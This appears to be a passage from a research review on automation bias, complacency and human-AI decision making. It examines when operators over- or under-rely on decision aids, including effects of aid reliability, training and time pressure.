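| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Clinicians improved the result by correcting the AI in three of the seven cases, and in all three they were at least slightly better than the AI to begin with. Wherever the AI was better, their corrections made the result worse than the AI's alone.

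Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts support a different explanation. In the four unsuccessful data sets, clinicians made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Those who were right at first kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time after seeing a wrong answer from the AI, but those who were wrong at first also kept theirs 59% to 84% of the time after seeing the right one. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may have made them more reluctant to change it. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, so their mistakes may not have resembled those of a real system.

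The data do not record why clinicians overrode the AI. Still, when an algorithm performs better than its operator, a reasonable rule would be for the operator to overrule it because of a specific fact it lacks, such as the call from the airport, and not because of a general feeling that it is wrong.

### Is an unreliable aid worse than none?

Researchers often repeat that an aid which is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time is worse than no aid. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They scored 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no significant difference. A line through the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

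Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured how large each effect was, not just whether it was significant. Their line crossed between harm and benefit at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, the line had no crossing point.

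Aids of similar reliability also had very different effects. In one of the two studies that found harm, both aids were right 60% of the time. The one that never missed an event but raised many false alarms greatly harmed both measures of performance. The other, which missed most events but raised no false alarms, harmed one measure and slightly helped the other. In an unrelated visual search task, an aid that was right 67% of the time helped a great deal.

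A reliability figure also depends on what counts as a case. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. It passed the 65% mark when they credited it for all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and fell short when they credited it for none. In the warship example, an aid that always answered "not hostile" would be useless, yet it would be right for 20 aircraft out of 21, or 95%.

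There is no reason in principle for a threshold at 70%. If an aid is right 70% of the time for both hostile and harmless aircraft, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which makes it a somewhat better cue than the position outside the corridor. A person who gave the warning exactly that weight would benefit from it, apart from the time it takes to read. A weak aid does harm when people give it too much weight or let it distract them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) notes that people may keep depending on an aid below about 75% even when they would do better to ignore it.

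People adjust to some extent to how reliable an aid is. A meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found that when a smaller share of an aid's alarms is correct, people accept the alarms unchecked less often and check them against other information more often. These checks protect against bad advice but use up the time the aid was supposed to save.

Later experiments have not confirmed a threshold at 70%. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time helped people detect signals. An aid that was right 60% of the time did not help, which is different from doing harm. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students sort shapes into two categories. Their correct answers were slower with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid. But with two categories,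 such an aid is no better than a coin toss, so the result is weak evidence about an aid that is right 70% of the time.

A better standard is how accurate the operator would be without the aid. Following an aid that is right 75% of the time makes an operator who would be right 80% of the time less accurate, but makes one who would be right 55% of the time more accurate. An average can still hide serious failures. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse, so which cases an aid gets wrong matters as well as how many.

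### Do people and machines together beat the better of the two?

People often use good aids too little. Participants in *Ironic efficiency* used the most reliable aids least efficiently because they gave them too little weight. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if signals and non-signals were equally common and it favoured neither answer. The aid also displayed how certain it was. People still combined its judgement with their own about as badly as the least efficient models in the comparison, and less well than pairs of people combined theirs.

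*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early review of such combinations, covering 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, which is roughly 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This second comparison is demanding because the designer of a real system has to know in advance which of the two is better.

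When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same method. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, as the officer would with a decision aid.

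Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, the kind that writes text and answers open questions. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review by the same researchers, covers it. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. This estimate of the shortfall is larger than the earlier review's 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is not good evidence that the shortfall has grown.

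Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as something to investigate further, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows why the gains are so small. It compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that ranged from science to detecting deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 50% of the time. The best method of choosing between their answers, based on how confident each was, raised accuracy to 69.3%.

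People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing whichever was right each time would have given an accuracy of about 78%. But the model's confidence was nearly as high when it was wrong as when it was right, which made it a poor guide to when a person should decide.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. This raised accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong. The participants were not experts, so specialists might add more. The study was also too small to detect an overall gain of less than one point.

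Combinations of people and machines can do better than this. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. Some had recommendations from a conventional optimisation algorithm, and others had recommendations from a language model that had received the algorithm's output. The people with the language model scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people with only the algorithm, and the language model with the algorithm but no person. Ordering stock is very different from air defence, but the experiment shows that a person can improve on the results of an algorithm and a language model working together.

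## Why do operators accept wrong advice and miss automation failures?

An operator with other work waiting may accept the machine's answer without first forming their own opinion, because accepting it takes almost no time. When people do compare advice with their own opinion, they often give good advice too little weight.

Suppose a program on the warship monitors the radar tracks and alerts the officer to any aircraft that might be hostile. If it gives no alert about an attacker and the officer doesn't notice the attacker either, the officer has made an *omission error*. If it labels an airliner as hostile and the officer acts on the label despite contradictory evidence from other cues on the screen, the officer has made a *commission error*. Researchers trace these errors to complacency, which is monitoring the automation less than its real failure rate warrants, and automation bias, which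 is letting its output replace one's own search for evidence.

### Where the attention goes

Researchers used to study the acceptance of wrong advice (automation bias) separately from the failure to notice automation failures (complacency). Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The manual tasks tend to win because they usually get worse as soon as the operator neglects them, whereas the automated task mostly goes well unwatched.

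*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) recounts a crash that fits this explanation. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet was preoccupied with a light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft slowly lost height and hit the ground in clear weather.

Experience can then strengthen the habit. Because the automation usually works, an operator who skips a check usually suffers no consequences and has a little more reason to skip the next one. An operator who rarely checks also won't discover the failures that do no harm, so the automation seems more reliable than it is. Noticing a failure can weaken the habit. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that such bad experiences had stronger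 effects than good ones.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model also allows for differences between people. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation, and then how often they would check it in imagined situations. The two sets of answers were correlated, with a magnitude of 0.42. But both were self-reported, and people may not know how often they would really check.

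An operator whose mind is elsewhere can look at a reading without taking it in. Merritt and colleagues cite two attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, neither of which worked. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka also raises the possibility that people notice contradictory information but discount it because they believe the aid.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recorded which readings participants clicked open in a life-support simulation like the one in Manzey's comparison of degrees of automation. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the 23 participants followed it. Four-fifths of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The remaining fifth, only three or four people, had opened every one of them and still ordered the wrong repair.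 We can't tell from the clicks whether they failed to take the readings in or saw the conflict and followed the aid anyway.

### Missing what the machine misses

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

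After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. People who did the monitoring by hand detected over 70% of malfunctions, according to Gouraud and colleagues. High reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because the constant condition included automation that was consistently unreliable. Perhaps people stop noticing a steady rate of failure, while a change in reliability reminds them that the automation can fail.

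When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. They could evidently see the malfunctions, so the problem in the first experiment was how they divided their attention.

An operator with nothing else to do may still monitor poorly. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system. The pilots tended to think about unrelated matters rather than use the spare time to plan ahead. A half-hour laboratory session is also a milder test of vigilance than a night watch on a ship. The attention that automation frees can therefore go to another task, or to no task at all, instead of to monitoring the automated system.

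### Following wrong advice

Skitka's research group studied both kinds of error with a similar simulation. In one experiment, 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. An unanswered gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The session had 100 events over about an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid was fallible but that the gauges and the map were always right.

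Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though the correct information was on the screen each time.

Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for students without it, because it helped them with the routine ones. Over-reliance is often hard to judge because average performance can improve while one kind of error, possibly the most dangerous, becomes much more frequent.

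The students did not think the aid was infallible either. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time on either measure. Their errors had more to do with whether they felt the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map. That feeling correlated strongly with commission errors (0.66). Telling operators only how often an aid fails may therefore change their beliefs without changing what they do.

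Airline pilots have more at stake than students in a laboratory and much more training. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation failed to report some problems and gave a false engine-fire warning. The pilots shut down the engine even though they had been reminded of five other signs of an engine fire to look for, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

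When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. This makes crew interviews less reliable in accident investigations, because a pilot can sincerely report having checked a warning against other cues when no such cues existed.

These pilots made omission errors despite their professional experience, and the more experienced ones were more prone to them. By contrast, in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, less experienced radiologists seemed more inclined to follow wrong recommendations from a decision-support system for reading mammograms, although the wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. Both patterns would make sense if expertise helps people recognise bad advice but long experience of reliable equipment makes them less likely to look for problems. This is a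 guess, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

Doctors do not always defer to AI, however, as the clinicians in Campagner's data sets showed after committing to a diagnosis of their own.

### How often should an operator check?

The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that the word "complacency" blames the operator for missing a signal when the fault may lie in the design of the system (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Moray argues that a missed failure doesn't by itself show complacency, because nobody can watch everything at once and it may be right to look rarely at something that rarely fails. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look and then show that the real one looked less often.

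A small calculation makes the point. Suppose the identification system on the warship breaks down without warning about once in 500 minutes. Checking it takes the officer away from other work, at a cost of 1 unit per check. A breakdown costs 10 units for every minute that it goes unnoticed. If the officer checks at regular intervals, a breakdown will go unnoticed for half an interval on average. The expected costs per hour are then:

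| Time between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of unnoticed breakdowns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 0.6 | 60.6 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 36 | 37 |

Ten minutes is the best possible interval. In general, it is

T = √(2c / (λ × h))

where c is the cost of a check, λ is the number of breakdowns per minute and h is the cost of each minute that a breakdown goes unnoticed. Here that gives √(2 / (0.002 × 10)) = 10.

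Suppose an experimenter counts a breakdown as missed unless the officer notices it within two minutes. An officer who checks every ten minutes, the ideal interval, will miss 80% of breakdowns. If the system were a hundred times more reliable, the ideal interval would be 100 minutes and the officer would miss 98%. An officer can therefore monitor perfectly and still miss most breakdowns. But an officer who checked the original system only once an hour would be complacent by Moray's standard and would incur three times the necessary losses.

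People adjust how often they look at something according to how much there is to see. John Senders found in an early experiment that people looked at a dial more often the faster its pointer moved, and *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated the experiment with modern eye tracking. Professional pilots also adjust where they look, as eye tracking of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator showed. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot's average time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, fell from 213 seconds to 48, while time on the navigation display rose from 18 to 53. Pilots need the attitude indicator less when they are no longer steering by it, so this change isn't evidence of complacency without a figure for how much attention the indicator still needed.

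In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson supplied such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. They assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and calculated which way had the lowest penalty. The best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, unlike in the warship calculation. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. This is some evidence of complacency even by Moray's test, although it depends on the penalties the researchers chose.

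Skitka's results also do not fit well with the idea that her students were saving their attention for a better use. If they had been, the aided students should have steered more accurately, but their steering was not significantly better. For the airline pilots, checking the other signs of fire would have taken seconds, while shutting down a healthy engine is a serious step.

Moray's objection is strong against any experiment that measures only how many failures people miss. It is weaker where checking takes little effort and a mistake has serious consequences. He seems to be right about blame in either case. If most people in an experiment, including trained professionals, make the same error, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to solve it.

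### What reduces these errors

Mosier and colleagues tried holding their airline pilots accountable as a remedy, but it had no significant effect. The pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Skitka tested other measures with 144 students, who faced six unannounced events and six wrong instructions, as before. Half of the crews had a second member who shared responsibility for monitoring, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Neither measure made a significant difference. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which may partly explain why adding a second person helped so little.

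Training helped students reject some wrong advice. Students who learned only that they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average. Those told that they *must* verify them followed 3.31, which was not significantly better. Students who received a short explanation of omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group (about 0.75 standard deviations). But they still followed more than two in five wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as the other groups. Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate.

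Letting people experience failures works better than describing them, at least for the kind of failure they experience. In the life-support experiment, Bahner and colleagues warned all the participating engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenters made sure the students found out.

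During the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The group that had experienced missed faults also opened more readings while the aid reported nothing wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14. Yet across both groups, those who caught the fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. With groups of about a dozen, only a large difference would have been detectable, but the link between checking and catching the failure is still less certain than the attentional explanation would suggest.

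Three faults later the aid missed another one, and this time 22% of the untrained group missed it too, compared with 18% of the trained group. The untrained participants had learned nearly as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from training. For an operator at work, however, that first failure may cause an accident.

The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the end, the two groups followed it about equally often. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, participants who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable and keep trusting the others.

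An exercise for the warship's crew would therefore have to include attackers that the program fails to report as well as airliners that it labels as hostile. We don't know how often the crew would need to repeat it. Bahner's participants took the test on the same day as the training. A crew might wait years for a real failure, and every uneventful day would give them another reason to stop checking.

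## Does time pressure increase over-reliance?

An officer who has only ten seconds to classify an aircraft may have no time to check the machine's answer, and may therefore rely on it more. Several experiments have found that people do rely more on an aid under time pressure, but others found no change, and one found that people with less time to decide followed advice less. The experiments also measure different things. People may follow an aid more often under time pressure without following its mistakes more often, and either change can make the combined performance of person and aid better or worse.

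A calculation with invented numbers shows how these can come apart. Suppose the officer on the warship, working alone, classifies 85% of aircraft correctly with a minute for each and 70% with ten seconds. Suppose too that the officer adopts the aid's answer in some share of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and judges alone in the rest. The joint accuracy is then

f × a + (1 − f) × p

where f is the share of cases in which the officer adopts the aid's answer, a is the aid's accuracy and p is the officer's own.

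| | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One minute, officer adopts 30% of answers | 88% | 77.5% |
| Ten seconds, officer adopts 30% of answers | 77.5% | 67% |
| Ten seconds, officer adopts 80% of answers | 90% | 62% |

Following the good aid more often fully offsets the harm from the deadline, even though the officer now accepts 80% of the aid's mistakes instead of 30%, but following the poor aid more often adds to the harm. We can't distinguish these situations with an experiment that only counts how often people follow advice.

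### Searching for targets

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that people depended more on automation when they were under time pressure. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated diagnosis, and the researchers varied both its reliability and the time available. The greater dependence improved overall performance when the automation was highly reliable and worsened it when reliability was low.

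Time pressure helped by reducing under-use of the aid. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) report that people who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, whereas people in a hurry tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, as expected, because someone who can easily spot a target has little to gain from an aid.

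Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey did not find this benefit in two luggage-screening experiments, where time pressure never improved the joint performance of person and aid. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure harmed only the people who worked alone. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that their participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations.

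Advice that comes second may therefore protect people from the harm of a deadline, at least in this task. But Rice's group reported a larger benefit, with hurried people doing as well as the automation or better.

In an earlier experiment on how people inspect luggage images, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*) had 45 novices look for guns and knives by uncovering each X-ray image piece by piece with a mouse. One group had ten seconds per image and the other five. For half the session, an aid that was right 85% of the time gave its verdict before each image appeared.

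The researchers found no evidence that people depended on the aid more under time pressure, although people with the aid stopped searching sooner when a bag contained no weapon. Accuracy was 90.4% in the group with ten seconds and 83.7% in the group with five. Most of the difference came from missed weapons rather than false alarms. People were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without (88.3%).

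Following this aid more often would hardly have helped, because it was less accurate than people who had ten seconds and about as accurate as people who had five. Rieger and colleagues make a similar point and add that Rice's group used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the automation. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which matters more.

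### Matching faces

One experiment measured all three effects separately. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers told participants this.

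People followed the system more under time pressure, changing their answer on 17.7% of trials with two seconds and 14.8% with ten. Most of this increase could have come from more opportunities to switch rather than greater trust. Calculated from the reported averages, their first answers were wrong on about 37% of trials with two seconds and 32% with ten, so they disagreed with the system more often when hurried. Initial errors were about 15% more frequent with two seconds than with ten, and changes of answer were about 20% more frequent.

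The evidence on wrong advice is inconclusive. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell between the first and final answers by 44% of its initial value with a two-second limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. This suggests that hurried people accepted more of the system's errors, but the interaction was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

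The system improved accuracy at every time limit, and most at two seconds. Final accuracy was 77.6% with two seconds and 79.8% with ten, so the aid removed most of the difference due to the time limit. Both figures are far below the system's own accuracy of 92.3%. Hua and colleagues had run an earlier version of the experiment with easier faces, and its results were in the same direction but not significant.

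Even at two seconds, these participants' main problem was that they relied too little on a good aid. They could have gained almost 15 percentage points by always following it.

### Estimating tumour cells

The participants in these experiments were mostly novices or members of the public. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts on a task from their own profession, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells.

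Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's wrong advice. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong without the AI gave a correct answer that matched its correct advice. The 7% is a share of all aided assessments, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have followed the AI at a higher rate when it was wrong.

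Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, which happened 19 times both with and without the countdown. But the resulting estimates were less accurate with the countdown, off by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it.

To see how errors can grow without becoming more frequent, it helps to measure how far advice moves an estimate. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

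Weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If an expert first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. If the true figure is 18%, the advice has moved a correct judgement to the wrong side of the 25% threshold. With a weight of 0.6, the final estimate would be 32%, which is a larger error but still counts as one overturned judgement.

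Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1:

Normalised reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

This also gives 0.5 in the example. Across the experts, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. The researchers suggest that this greater reliance made the errors larger.

However, the average increase in reliance seems too small to explain the larger errors. Even if an expert and the AI are 60 points apart, an extra weight of 0.06 moves the final estimate by only 3.6 points, whereas the average error grew by more than 8. There were only 19 cases in each group and the errors varied widely, so the increase in error may be partly or wholly due to chance.

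The normalised measure ignores direction, so an expert who moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, would have a weight of advice of −0.5 but a normalised reliance of 0.25. It also counts ordinary variation as reliance. The estimates were two weeks apart, so experts would have given somewhat different answers the second time even without advice. If estimates vary more when people hurry, the countdown could have raised the score without making anyone pay more attention to the AI. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the score came from ordinary variation.

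The same problem affects the finding that more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, because they may simply repeat their own estimates more consistently. Normalised reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15, so the difference between the least and most experienced was about three times the effect of the countdown.

With the AI, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. Hurried experts with the AI did better than unhurried experts without it, although some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion analysis, found that time pressure hardly changed the experts' confidence, which averaged 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

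### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice is a common remedy for over-reliance, but it takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured this tradeoff. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a different set of logical rules to each patient. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI that would have averaged 0.70 on its own gave a recommendation and a short explanation, either when the patient was presented or after the participant's first answer.

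In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw no timer, while others saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Over-reliance here means the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's final answer.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
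|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Time pressure clearly increased over-reliance when people saw the AI's advice before answering, and the increase was smaller when they answered first. Still, the two AI groups' average scores did not differ significantly, with or without the timer, because people who followed the AI faster also accepted its good recommendations faster.

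Without the timer, people earned about 0.6 points per minute under both arrangements. With it, people who saw the advice first earned about 1.1 points per minute, and people who answered first earned about 0.8. Showing the advice first may therefore be better when patients are queuing, even though it produces more over-reliance, but it may not be better if each mistake has very serious consequences.

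Swaroop and colleagues also looked at who benefits from answering before seeing the AI's advice. They divided participants in half by how much they over-relied, and analysed a group that received a random mixture of answering first, seeing advice first and getting no advice. Under time pressure, those who over-relied more scored about 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when the advice came first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that designers can help people who over-rely on the AI without slowing everyone down.

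The deadline had a weaker effect in a first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. Over-reliance on advice that came first was 0.51 without the timer and 0.56 with it, but the difference was not significant. People who had worked under time pressure kept their faster habits after the timer disappeared, so the blocks without a timer were a poor comparison. A follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), reports exploratory evidence that people's strategies also depend on the kind of AI help they had seen before. If operators behave the same way, training them only on hurried exercises might teach them to skip checks even when they have time.

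The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's advice. People followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of study time depended on the task.

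A deadline may make people keep whatever answer they already have, which would explain both sets of results. That answer is the machine's when advice comes first and their own when they judge first, and changing either takes time. An officer who has a few seconds to react to advice after making a considered judgement might therefore rely on it too little, while an officer who has the same few seconds with the advice already on the screen might rely on it too much.

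### Asking for help

In most of these experiments, people received advice whether or not they wanted it. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), people could choose whether to use the automation. Sixteen participants, mostly students, assigned missiles to missions on a planning screen. The automation could produce a complete plan at once. Its plans always met the strict requirements, such as the right warhead for each mission, but were usually not the best possible.

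Participants had five minutes in the easier scenario. In the harder one, an order after three and a half minutes reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of calling on the automation more often were about twice as high in the harder scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither performance nor participants' sequences of steps differed significantly.

This is evidence of greater use, but not of over-reliance. The new order gave people a second plan to make and less time to make it, so time pressure was not their only reason to use the automation. Performance held up, so the extra help may have made up for the lost time.

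Some participants used the automation too little. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the priorities changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. An aid that operators must remember to request may therefore be of little use in the emergency it was designed for. Others refused to use an algorithm they knew was imperfect. The best performer in the harder scenario did use the automation, considered its plan good enough and changed one pair of missiles.

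### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably how accurate the aid is compared with a hurried operator. In the face-matching task, people with two seconds were right about 63% of the time and the system 92%, so following it more could only help on average. In the luggage task with the 85% aid, hurried people were about as accurate as the aid, so they had no reason to follow it more. Rice's group found both benefit and harm when they varied the aid's reliability within one task. A designer who tests operators only without a deadline will underestimate how useful the aid is when time is short.

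However, an aid's reliability cannot explain all the findings. Rieger and Manzey tested a highly reliable aid but found no gain from time pressure. In the alien puzzles, the aid was no better with the timer than without it, yet people accepted more of its mistakes when the advice came first.

How easily people could check the advice may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A deadline can increase over-reliance only by preventing a check that the operator would otherwise have made and that would have revealed the error. Hua's participants could not look at the photographs again after seeing the advice, however long they took to answer, so time pressure affected only how much they had seen beforehand. In the alien puzzles, all the rules stayed on the screen, so a person with time could work through them and catch a bad recommendation.

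In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants judged whether to accept the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Greater transparency about the advice improved their decisions but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Explanations help operators check advice, but reading them takes up some of the time needed for checking.

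Whether an experiment detects an increase in reliance also depends on the kind of judgement it measures. An officer who classifies an aircraft as hostile or not either accepts or rejects the machine's answer, but one who estimates a probability can move part of the way towards it, as the pathologists did with their percentages. A small increase in reliance might then make many estimates slightly worse without changing any classification, and an experiment that counts only wrong classifications would miss it.

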